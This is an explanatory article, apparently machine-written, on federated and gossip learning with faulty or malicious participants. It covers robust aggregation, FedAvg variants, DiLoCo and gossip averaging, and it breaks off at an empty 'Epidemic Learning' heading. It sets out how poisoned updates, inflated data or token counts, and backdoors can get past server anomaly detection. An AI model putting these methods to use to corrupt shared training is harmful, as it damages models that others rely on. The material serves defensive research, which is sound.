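# Federated and gossip learning with faulty or malicious participants: robust aggregation, quarantine of anomalous updates, and the limits of detection

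## Shared training and what one bad participant can do to it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the devices or organisations that hold it. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results and sends back an improved model. In gossip learning, there is no server, and participants average their models with one another. A team at Google introduced the term federated learning in 2016. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's phone keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among its uses, along with proposals to train across hospitals, drug companies and reinsurers.

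The usual way to combine the results is to average them, and a single participant can shift an average by any amount. That participant may be an attacker or a phone with a broken sensor.

### Weights, gradients and rounds

A model of this kind consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input (a photo, half a sentence) into an output (a label, the next word). Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data before every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch, takes a step, and repeats.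 Each step replaces $w$ with $w - \gamma g$, where $w$ is the vector of weights, $g$ is the estimated gradient and $\gamma$ is the step size.

Shared training works because the loss over everyone's data is the average of the participants' own losses, weighted by how much data each one holds, so the overall gradient is the same weighted average of their gradients. A server that has the gradients can therefore take a training step without access to any examples. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), the paper that named federated learning, started from this identity. Its method leaves the data where it is, both for privacy and because there is so much of it. A keyboard's training data, for example, is everything its owner types, including passwords. Each participant instead shares a vector called an update, which may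 be a gradient or the change in the weights after longer local training. The server can discard the update once it has applied it.

Shared training only partly protects users' privacy. McMahan and colleagues point out that if a model takes simple word counts as input, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

Training proceeds in rounds. In Avent and colleagues' template, the server starts each round by picking some participants and sending them the current weights. Each participant computes an update on its own data. The server then collects the updates, combines them into one and applies it to the weights.

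Because the data stays private, the server cannot inspect the examples behind an update, so it has no direct way to tell whether a client computed the update honestly or made it up. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates" among the problems a deployed system must solve, but left them outside the scope of their paper.

### Organisations and phones

How much harm one participant can do depends a good deal on how many others there are and how often it takes part. Researchers distinguish cross-silo systems, whose participants are organisations, from cross-device systems, whose participants are phones or other consumer hardware. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues.

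| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Hospitals, banks, companies, or one firm's separate data centres | Phones and other connected devices |
| Total number | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Present in one round | Nearly all | 50 to 5,000 |
| Identity | Named, and the same from round to round | No identifier; most devices take part once at most |
| Reliability | Almost always available | 5% or more of those drawn drop out |

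The boundary is loose. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) also puts the usual number of organisations at up to a hundred, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds.

A corrupt hospital in a group of ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round, and it can watch how the model responds and adjust its next update. A corrupt phone rarely takes part more than once. If a server draws 1,000 devices a round from a population of 100 million and trains for 1,000 rounds, any given phone has about a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen at all. Avent and colleagues conclude that an attacker with one client may be insignificant in a cross-device system, such as a network of phones, but could have enormous impact in a cross-silo one, such as a group of hospitals. The cross-device conclusion holds only if something limits the size of an update.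 Under a plain average, a phone chosen just once can overwrite the whole round's work, and Avent and colleagues cite research in which a single poisoned round was enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

### The Byzantine fault

Engineers studied this kind of participant long before anyone trained a neural network on phones. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes computer systems in which a failed component sends conflicting information to different parts of the system, which is worse than stopping. The paper presents the problem as a story in which several generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors who may send any message to anyone. According to Lamport's note on the paper, he used the generals because a cute story about dining philosophers had drawn so much attention to a rival problem. He originally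 made them Albanian, but changed this after a colleague pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan (condition A), and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one (condition B). The difficulty already appears with a commander and two lieutenants when one of the three is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports that his own order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, since the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever his order is "retreat". A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants follow different plans by ordering one to attack and the other to retreat.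 Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to any number of traitors, showing that with ordinary messages it takes at least $3m + 1$ generals to cope with $m$ traitors. Unforgeable signed messages remove this limit.

In machine learning, a Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, whether or not it intends harm. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, mention stalled processes and skewed data samples as everyday causes. Their proofs, however, assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine participants know the server's combining rule, see everyone else's vectors and can act together. A guarantee that holds under those assumptions also covers accidental faults, such as a broken sensor.

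Learning differs from the generals' problem in what counts as success. A trustworthy server easily satisfies condition A, because it computes one result and sends it to everyone. Condition B is harder. Lamport and colleagues declined to formalise it, remarking that a "bad plan" is difficult to define, and said only that the generals should combine their reports by "a robust method", such as a majority vote. A vote works when many loyal generals hold the same opinion, but in learning there is no single correct value for a majority to share. Updates are vectors with thousands or billions of entries, computed from different data, so two honest participants will practically never send the same one.

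Ideally, the server would average only the honest updates. But a Byzantine client can follow the protocol and lie only about its data, which makes it indistinguishable from an honest client with unusual data. For this reason, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, call it impossible to determine the honest average exactly and study how closely a server can approximate it.

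SGD can work with an approximation because its gradients are already estimates. Blanchard and colleagues give two conditions for the approximation to be good enough. Let $g$ be the true gradient. First, the server's combined vector, averaged over the randomness of the batches, must differ from $g$ by less than the length of $g$. The averaged vector then makes an acute angle with $g$, so the step still leads downhill on average. The second condition limits how much the combined vector fluctuates. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, give a geometric condition that doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. It uses the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. The combined vector must lie within a fixed multiple $c$ of the ball's radius from its centre, which puts it at most $c + 1$ radii from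 the honest average. They prove that some rule can always achieve this, with $c$ below $\sqrt{2}$, as long as honest clients are in the majority.

Without a server, condition A becomes an issue again, because a Byzantine peer can send different vectors to different neighbours. Lamport and colleagues show that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if rough agreement is enough and they only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) find the same proportion for learning in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, where peers without a server or a common clock can tolerate $f$ Byzantine members only if there are at least $3f + 1$ peers in total.

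### Why the mean fails

Suppose a model has one weight and seven participants each send a gradient for it. Five are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, for a mean of 1.04. With a step size of 0.1, the weight should fall by about 0.10. The other two send −10 each, which brings the mean of all seven to (5.2 − 20)/7 = −2.11. The weight therefore rises by 0.21, about twice as far as it should have fallen. The ball enclosing the honest gradients is the interval from 0.9 to 1.2, with centre 1.05 and radius 0.15, so the mean of all seven lies about 21 radii from the centre.

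Two attackers out of seven may sound like a lot, but one is enough, and the choice of weighting makes no difference. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule that multiplies each vector by a fixed non-zero number and adds up the results:

$$F(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \lambda_1 V_1 + \lambda_2 V_2 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n.$$

The plain mean is the case in which every $\lambda_i$ equals $1/n$. Let $U$ be any vector whatever, and let participant $n$ be Byzantine. It sends

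$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \lambda_1 V_1 - \dots - \lambda_{n-1} V_{n-1}\right).$$

Multiplying by $\lambda_n$ and adding the other terms cancels every honest contribution and leaves $F = U$, so no linear combination tolerates even one Byzantine participant.

A single attacker who joins the same five honest participants can make the mean of the six values exactly 0 by sending −5.2, which stops the weight from moving. It can make the mean −5 by sending −35.2.

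The server could set the attacker's $\lambda$ to zero only if it knew who the attacker was, as Blanchard and colleagues note. The formula requires the attacker to know everyone else's vectors, which a real attacker may not, but a guess works nearly as well because averaging divides the error in the guess by the number of participants. An attacker who wants a mean of 0 and estimates the honest sum at 5.0 sends −5.0 and gets a mean of 0.03. Weighting participants by how much data they have can give an attacker more influence if the server must rely on the amounts they report, because the attacker can overstate its own. Cambus and colleagues (2025) treat all clients as equal in size to limit this power.

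To cancel 999 honest vectors of similar length and direction, the attacker has to send one about 999 times as long, which a server can recognize by its size and then shorten or ignore. A rule that treats a vector differently depending on how it compares with a limit or with the other vectors is not a linear combination, so the lemma doesn't apply to it. Robust aggregation rules all rely on this exception to limit how far a minority can move the result.

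### Damage and backdoors

Under the lemma, the attacker can choose any $U$, and the choice depends on its goal. Avent and colleagues distinguish two goals. An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse at everything or keep training from converging, and pointing $U$ away from the true gradient is enough. A targeted attack plants a backdoor, behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses while the model performs normally on the rest. In their example, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. Other backdoors need no mark, and the model classifies all green cars as birds.

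For a backdoor, the attacker would choose a $U$ close to the honest average, shifted just enough to install the extra behaviour. Overall accuracy stays about the same, so the usual test of a model does not reveal the backdoor. Avent and colleagues report an experiment by Bhagoji and others in which attackers who controlled 10% of the devices got a backdoor past anomaly detectors on the server, using updates that looked much like ordinary ones. They add that defences against general damage often fail against backdoors. The two kinds of attack overlap, since one that ruins the model for all but a small group of users could be classed as either general damage or a backdoor.

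An attacker can pursue either goal through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, say by swapping labels, and the participant's software correctly computes an update from the bad data. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update itself. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because an attacker who controls the message can send any update that poisoned data would produce. It is doubtful that data poisoning can produce every update available through model poisoning, since the vector in the lemma's proof may not be the gradient of any dataset. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger but knew of no formal proof.

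A defence that works against arbitrary updates also works against poisoned data, for the same number of bad participants. It may be stricter than poisoned data requires, which is a drawback when honest participants hold very different data, because their updates then also vary widely. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 papers in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* and found that such differences make poisoning easier and undermine conventional robust aggregation.

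Data poisoning is the weaker attack, but Avent and colleagues expect that in cross-device systems many more clients may be able to poison data than to poison updates. Tampering with the software that sends updates takes some skill and access to the device, whereas anyone who can type can feed it false text.

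## Averaging through a server: federated averaging and its variants

McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging (FedAvg) in 2016, and it is now the most widely used way to train a model through a server. Because FedAvg takes a weighted mean, a single client can move the model anywhere. But most attackers also want to avoid detection, and how easy that is depends on choices engineers make for other reasons, such as how long clients train before reporting and how much weight each client gets.

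### One round of FedAvg

The server picks a random set $S$ of clients and sends them the current weights $w$. Client $k$ splits its $D_k$ examples into small batches and takes one SGD step per batch, often going through its data several times. It sends back its new weights $w_k$, and the server replaces $w$ with

$$\sum_{k \in S} \frac{D_k}{D}\, w_k, \qquad D = \sum_{k \in S} D_k.$$

Suppose the model has a single weight, currently 2.0, and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Local training changes their copies to 5.0, 3.0 and 1.5. The new weight is 0.1 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.3. An unweighted mean would give 3.17, because the client with 100 examples would count as much as the one with 600.

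McMahan and colleagues compared FedAvg with a simpler baseline, FedSGD, in which each client computes one gradient $g_k$ over all its data and shares it immediately. This is equivalent to FedAvg with a single local step, because if $w_k = w - \gamma g_k$, the weighted mean of the $w_k$ is $w$ minus $\gamma$ times the weighted mean of the gradients. FedAvg also lets clients take several local steps before they share their weights.

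Clients keep training locally between uploads to save bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone uploads at 1 MB/s or less, so extra computation on the phone is almost negligible by comparison. In one test, 100 clients trained a network to read handwritten digits, with ten clients taking part in each round. FedSGD needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, and FedAvg with 300 local steps per round needed 20. The gain shrank when the images were sorted so that most clients held only two of the ten digits; FedSGD then needed 483 rounds and FedAvg 229. On a next-word predictor trained on posts from over 500,000 authors, FedAvg reduced the number of rounds from 820 to 35.

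In FedAvg, every client starts the round from the same weights. This matters because averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't always work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the result was much worse than either network, but the average was better than both when the two had started from the same weights.

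### Lying about the amount of data

A client can overstate $D_k$. If the smallest client in the three-client example claims 9,100 examples instead of 100, its share rises from 10% to 91% and the new weight becomes 4.73 instead of 2.3. The client still sends 5.0, the honest result of its training, so a server that inspects only the vectors does not detect the false count.

With equal weights, a client can't gain influence by overstating its number of examples. But the small client now gets a third of the total weight without lying, and Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020) note in *Adaptive Federated Optimization* that weighting by the number of examples often works better. A reasonable compromise is to cap the number of examples credited to any client, which limits how much it can gain by lying. McMahan and colleagues used a similar limit in the next-word test, where each author contributed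 at most 5,000 words.

### Client drift

Local steps reduce communication, but each client minimises its own loss, and the clients' losses have different minima. Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single weight $w$. Client 1's loss is $2w^2$, with its minimum at 0, and client 2's is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-10)^2$, with its minimum at 10. The average of the two losses has its minimum at $w = 2$, closer to client 1's because client 1's loss has four times the curvature.

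If a round starts at 2 with a step size of 0.1, one local step takes the clients to 1.2 and 2.8, which average to 2, so the model stays where it should. Ten local steps take them to 0.01 and 7.21, which average to 3.61. Over many such rounds the model settles at 3.96, and longer local training would bring it close to 5, the midpoint between the two clients' own optima. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift in *SCAFFOLD*. They prove that it persists even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients, and that it can make FedAvg slower than ordinary SGD.

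A robust aggregation rule is designed to approximate the average of the honest updates, but drift makes that average wrong. In this example, after ten local steps, it moves the model by 1.61 at a point where the true gradient is zero. Drift also makes false updates harder to detect. After one local step, the honest updates are −0.8 and +0.8, so a false update of +5 stands out. After ten, they are −1.99 and +5.21, so the same false update falls within their range.

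### FedProx: a penalty for straying

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, hold the clients closer together with a method called FedProx. Each client minimises its own loss plus a penalty for leaving the model it received:

$$F_k(w') + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w' - w \rVert^2,$$

where $F_k$ is the client's loss, $w'$ its local copy and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\mu = 10$ in the two-client example, and each client minimising this sum exactly, the updates from $w = 2$ are −0.57 and +0.73. Over many rounds the model settles at 2.41, much nearer to 2 than before, though still not there. The price is speed, since every round covers less ground.

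FedProx also accepts unfinished work from devices that miss the deadline. A FedAvg server commonly drops these devices, which can bias the model if slow devices hold unusual data. Li and colleagues simulated rounds in which 50% or 90% of the chosen devices could not complete their 20 passes. In the highly heterogeneous settings, FedProx improved test accuracy over FedAvg by 22 percentage points on average. When all devices held similar data, dropping the slow ones did little harm.

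A Byzantine client can ignore the penalty, because the client computes it on its own device and the server cannot check it. The penalty still helps a defender by narrowing the range of honest updates that an attacker can hide in. Accepting partial work makes detection harder, because a client that sends back almost nothing may be a slow phone or may be pretending to train.

### SCAFFOLD: correcting each step

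Karimireddy and colleagues' own method, SCAFFOLD, tries to cancel the drift. Each client keeps a vector $c_k$, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps $c$, an estimate of the average gradient. Every local step becomes

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \gamma\,(g_k - c_k + c).$$

Subtracting $c_k$ and adding $c$ replaces the client's own pull with the average pull of all clients. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) derives the ideal correction from the client's gradient at the shared optimum, where the corrected gradient should be zero. In the two-client example, the gradients at $w = 2$ are 8 and −8, so $c_1 = 8$, $c_2 = -8$ and $c = 0$. Both corrected gradients are then zero, so the clients stay at 2 however many steps they take.

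Karimireddy and colleagues tested the methods on images of handwritten characters divided among 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each round. The table gives the number of rounds that a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. In the SGD rows, each client computes a single update from all its data.

| Method | Local passes | Data sorted by label | 10% shuffled, rest sorted | Fully shuffled |
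|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | single update | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg | 20 | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| FedProx | 1 | over 1,000 | 979 | 459 |
| FedProx | 20 | over 1,000 | 916 | 351 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| SCAFFOLD | 20 | 266 | 11 | 4 |

The FedProx figures probably understate its performance, because the penalty was fixed at $\mu = 1$ and tuning might have helped. SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg is large on fully sorted data but modest when a tenth of the data is shuffled.

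SCAFFOLD's advantage disappears when clients rarely return. Reddi and colleagues tested it on tasks with a small sample of clients in each round and found it no better than FedAvg, and sometimes worse. One of their datasets, questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, has 342,477 clients. Few are drawn twice, so most never use the correction they stored. When clients do return, their stored correction may be many rounds out of date.

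SCAFFOLD also gives an attacker a second vector to falsify, the change in $c_k$ that each client sends along with its model update. The server adds the average of these changes to $c$, so a false change $v$ from one of $N$ clients shifts $c$ by $v/N$. Honest clients compute their changes from their own gradients, which does not remove the shift, so it stays until the server resets $c$ or the attacker reverses it. Meanwhile, every honest client adds the error to every local step. This moves all their model updates in the same direction, so the error does not make any of them an outlier. Any rule that limits outliers must therefore cover both the model updates and the changes in $c_k$.

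### FedOpt and FedAdam: an optimiser on the server

Reddi and colleagues interpret FedAvg differently, as SGD on the server. Let $\Delta$ be the average of the clients' changes $w_k - w$. FedAvg adds $\Delta$ to $w$, which is the same as one SGD step with step size 1 if the server treats $-\Delta$ as a gradient. They call $-\Delta$ a pseudo-gradient because it is not the gradient of any single loss function. The server can pass this pseudo-gradient to any optimiser, and they call the resulting family of algorithms FedOpt. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) uses the same framework and obtains FedSGD and FedAvg from it by changing the settings.

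The best-known member, FedAdam, applies the Adam optimiser on the server. It keeps a running average $m$ of recent updates and a running average $v$ of their squares, entry by entry:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\Delta, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\Delta^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\tau}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's step size, $\tau$ is a small constant, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old updates fade from the averages. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives large steps to entries that seldom change, such as those for rare words. This helps most with text. On Stack Overflow, FedAdam predicted the next word correctly 25.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for FedAvg, but on lines from Shakespeare the two were nearly equal, at 57.0% and 56.9%.

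The optimiser runs on the server because, as *FDA-Opt* (2025) points out, a single client usually has too little data for reliable running averages and often cannot store them between rounds. But a server-side optimiser does not correct drift. Reddi and colleagues show that well-chosen step sizes reduce the effect of differences between clients' data without removing it, and suggest adding SCAFFOLD-style corrections where the differences are severe.

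The running averages also prolong the effect of a false update. Suppose an attacker makes one entry of $\Delta$ 1,000 times its usual size for a single round. With Reddi and colleagues' settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.99$), dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ keeps that round's step to about its normal size. But $m$ keeps moving the entry in the attacker's direction for about 40 rounds, and $\sqrt{v}$ is now about 100 times too large, which shrinks honest steps by the same factor. Those steps take around 800 rounds to recover to half their normal size. A subtler attacker can exploit the large steps for rare words, because a small false value in an entry that honest clients leave near zero produces a nearly full-sized step.

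### DiLoCo: the same structure in data centres

DiLoCo, a method for training large language models, has the same two layers. Several groups of chips, called learners, each train a copy of the model on their own share of the text with an inner optimiser. After a fixed number of steps, an outer optimiser treats the learners' average change as a gradient. The outer optimiser is usually SGD with momentum, which gives better models than plain averaging. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) cites Reddi and colleagues for the outer step.

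Ordinary DiLoCo makes every learner wait for the slowest. In the decoupled version, published in April 2026, learners never wait. A central program, the syncer, collects one of 24 pieces of the model at each step, covering the whole model every 24 steps. It goes ahead once a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported, and it uses any spare time as a grace window for latecomers. The quorum can be as low as one. In a test on chips of different speeds with a quorum of one, the grace window raised the average score on a set of text benchmarks from 51.4 to 55.3. Waiting for all eight learners scored 54.4 and left chips idle.

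The team then simulated crashes while training a model with 5 billion parameters. They assumed that each chip fails once a year, which means a failure about every 26 seconds in a system of 1.2 million chips. With eight decoupled learners, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% in a conventional system that shrinks when chips fail and grows again when they recover. Text scores were nearly the same (69.8 and 69.7), and the conventional system scored slightly higher on images.

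These measures protect against machines that stop or slow down, not against a learner that keeps running and sends false information, and the design makes this fairly easy to do. The syncer weights each learner by the number of tokens (word fragments) it has processed, multiplied by its tokens per step, and takes both counts from the learner's own reports. If one of eight otherwise equal learners reports ten times as many tokens, its weight rises a hundredfold and it controls 93% of the average. With a quorum of one, a learner that reports alone controls the whole average. The method also averages the lengths of the updates separately from their directions, but this puts no upper limit on the average length.

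Asynchronous training gives attackers another opportunity. A learner that returns after a crash has old weights, so its honest update may no longer suit the current model. A server that accepts such updates must also accept them from an attacker who pretends to be late and uses the delay to see how the model has changed before choosing what to send.

### Choosing a variant

For phones and other consumer devices, FedAvg with one or two local passes is a sensible default, and FedAdam is worth adding when the data is text. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, place vehicles and mobile base stations in the same cross-device group. FedProx suits fleets where many devices run out of time and hold different data. SCAFFOLD doesn't suit this group because most devices never return. Whichever variant the server runs, it should cap or ignore reported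 data sizes and limit outliers before an update reaches the optimiser's running averages.

A group of hospitals or banks can use SCAFFOLD, because the same few members take part in nearly every round. It makes sense when their data differ sharply and the server can screen the correction terms as well as the updates. FedSGD is still useful if the members have fast connections and distrust one another.

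It usually takes more rounds, but it prevents drift and keeps honest updates close together. On the fully sorted data in the table, however, it needed fewer rounds than FedAvg with 20 local passes.

DiLoCo and its decoupled version suit a single company that trains across its own data centres, where machines may crash but nobody has a reason to send false updates. An operator that admits outside learners, as some language-model projects do, should be the one to distribute the training text, so that it knows the token counts. It should also set the quorum high enough that honest learners always outnumber the bad ones it expects.

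## Averaging between peers without a server

FedAvg sends every model update through one server, so training stops if the server fails and can't begin unless the participants trust it. Peers can reach nearly the same average without a server by repeatedly averaging their models with those of a few others. This works well when the peers are well connected, but when connections are sparse, information spreads slowly and the peers' models differ noticeably for much of the training.

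### Gossip averaging

The method comes from sensor networks. Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues (2006), in *Randomized Gossip Algorithms*, consider sensors that each take a noisy reading of the same temperature. The best estimate is the average of all the readings, but each sensor has little power and can reach only its neighbours. In their algorithm, each sensor has a clock that ticks at random times. At each tick, the sensor contacts a random neighbour, and both replace their values with the average of the two. Averaging over a network is an older idea. Colin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives*, list a 1984 thesis by Tsitsiklis among the earliest work on it.

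Suppose four peers hold 8, 0, 0 and 0, so the true mean is 2. If the first two average their values, the four hold 4, 4, 0 and 0. If the second and third then do the same, they hold 4, 2, 2 and 0, and an exchange between the first and fourth leaves every peer with 2. Most other orders take longer, but no exchange changes the total of 8, so the value the peers finally agree on must be the true mean.

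### The mixing matrix and the spectral gap

Peers can also average all at once. In this example, the same four peers are on a ring, and each replaces its value with the mean of its own and its two neighbours' values. The last column gives the distance from the true mean of 2, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

| Round | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 | Peer 4 | Distance |
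|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.77 |

The distance shrinks threefold per round. To see why, write the weights as a mixing matrix $W$, in which the entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight that peer $i$ gives to peer $j$'s value:

$$W = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&1\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

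One round turns the list of values $x$ into $Wx$. Each row of $W$ sums to 1, so every peer computes a weighted mean. Each column also sums to 1, which keeps the total of the values unchanged. A matrix of non-negative weights with both properties is called doubly stochastic.

If the columns don't sum to 1, the peers can converge to a number other than their average. Suppose three peers in a line hold 6, 0 and 0, and each repeatedly takes the plain mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. They converge to 1.71 instead of 2. If the middle peer holds the 6, they converge to 2.57, because it has two neighbours and the others have one. A common remedy sets the weight on each link to $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the larger of the two peers' neighbour counts, and each peer applies the remaining weight to its own value.

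Averaging multiplies some patterns of values by a constant. These patterns are the eigenvectors of $W$, and the constants are its eigenvalues. If all the peers agree, a round changes nothing, so that pattern has eigenvalue 1. On the four-peer ring, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 shrinks to a third of its size, and 1, −1, 1, −1 does the same but also changes sign. Every disagreement is a mixture of patterns like these, which is why the distance falls by exactly a factor of three.

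The spectral gap is 1 minus the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues for the patterns of disagreement. For this ring, it is 2/3. Each round removes at least this share of the remaining disagreement. A gap of 1 means a single round produces full agreement, as when every peer averages with every other, and a gap of 0 means some disagreement never fades. For random exchanges, *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* (2010) uses the second-largest eigenvalue of the average of the possible matrices.

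A gap of 0 can arise by accident. If each peer on the four-peer ring ignores its own value and takes the mean of its two neighbours' values, 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 0, 4, 0, 4, then 4, 0, 4, 0, and the values alternate between these two patterns forever. Each peer can prevent this by giving its own value some weight in the average.

Long rings mix slowly. With weights of one third, a ring of 10 peers has a gap of 0.13 and may need 8 rounds to shrink a disagreement threefold, while a ring of 100 has a gap of 0.0013 and may need about 830. Better-chosen weights don't always help much. Boyd and colleagues showed how to find the contact probabilities that make gossip fastest, and how nodes can compute them using only local messages. On some networks, the best probabilities make gossip far faster than picking neighbours evenly does. But on random geometric graphs, the usual model of wireless sensors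 scattered over an area, the time needed grows at the same rate with network size under both choices. With either choice, gossip on those graphs takes on the order of $n^2/\log n$ transmissions, which *Greedy Gossip with Eavesdropping* (2009) and other later methods tried to reduce.

### From averaging to training

Decentralised SGD adds learning to the averaging. In each round, peer $i$ takes a step on its own data and then averages the resulting weights with its neighbours':

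$$w_i' = w_i - \gamma g_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\, w_j'.$$

FedAvg with one local step fits the same scheme if a hub connects all the participants. *Decentralized Federated Learning by Partial Message Exchange* (2026) treats server-based learning as the special case where the network is a star.

Local steps move the peers' models apart and averaging brings them closer, so they never quite agree. Suppose the four peers on the ring have the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-8)^2$ for peer 1 and $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ for the rest. The average loss is smallest at $w=2$. With a step size of 0.1, the peers settle at 2.14, 2.05, 1.76 and 2.05. Their mean is 2, but each peer has only its own copy. A peer checking for suspicious neighbours therefore has to allow for incomplete averaging as well as differences in data.

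Theory shows what a small gap costs. de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic Learning*, compare their own method with D-PSGD, the best-known form of decentralised SGD. After $T$ rounds with $n$ peers whose data differ, the known bound on D-PSGD's average squared gradient is, up to constants,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}} + \frac{1}{(pT)^{2/3}} + \frac{1}{pT},$$

where $p$ is the spectral gap. The first term doesn't contain $p$. Once it dominates, the network no longer slows training down, and twice as many peers need half as many rounds. It overtakes the second term after about $n^3/p^4$ rounds. On a ring, $1/p$ grows as $n^2$, which makes this $n^{11}$.

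| Connections | Messages each peer sends per round | Growth of $1/p$ | Rounds before the first term dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | $n^2$ | $n^{11}$ |
| Torus (a grid whose edges wrap around) | 4 | $n$ | $n^7$ |
| Random graph | about $\log n$ | constant | about $n^3$ |

These are upper bounds, and real training is rarely so bad. They are still a good reason to avoid rings, because adding a few randomly placed links per peer keeps the gap from shrinking as the network grows.

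### Models that travel between random peers

In *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data*, Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2011) started from a harder case, in which each peer holds a single record, such as one user's profile. A peer can't train a useful model on one record, and the record must stay where it is for privacy, so peers exchange models instead of data. At regular intervals, each peer sends its newest model to a random peer. The recipient averages this model with the previous one it received, trains the average for one step on its own record, and stores the result to send later. As many models circulate as there are peers, and each improves as it is trained on more records.

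Averaging is especially useful here because the models are linear, meaning they multiply each input feature by a weight and classify by the sign of the sum. The average of several linear models makes the same prediction as a vote among them, with each vote weighted by the size of its sum. Each merged model therefore combines the predictions of all its ancestors, but a peer only has to send one model. In simulations, learning was several orders of magnitude faster with merging than when models were passed between peers without being merged.

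Ormándi and colleagues were surprised that learning was slower in their tests when a peer trained both models on its record before averaging them, instead of averaging first and then training. Training first had looked better for the training rule they used, which treats correctly and incorrectly classified examples differently. They suggest that models stay more independent when they are trained on different peers' records before merging than when both are trained on the same record.

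They also tested gossip in a simulation that lost half of all messages, delayed the rest by up to ten sending intervals, and kept about 10% of the peers offline at any moment. The models still converged to the right answer, though by their account the delays alone slowed learning about fivefold and the lost messages doubled that slowdown. These failures were all accidental. Each model carries a count of its training steps, and a higher count makes its next step smaller. A merged model keeps the larger count, so a single peer that reported an enormous one could stop learning across the network.

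Each model must be sent to a random peer, but no peer has a complete list of the others. A peer-sampling service solves this by having peers gossip addresses too. In NewsCast, the service Ormándi and colleagues used, each peer keeps a short list of addresses and regularly swaps random parts of it with other peers. The lists change constantly, so choosing from one's own list is close to choosing at random from the whole network. Peers send the addresses, typically about 20, along with the models, so no extra messages are needed. A hostile peer can make the choice less random by handing out its accomplices' addresses.

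The voting argument doesn't apply to neural networks. According to de Vos and colleagues, nobody had yet proved that this kind of gossip learning converges for the type of loss function neural networks have.

### Epidemic Learning

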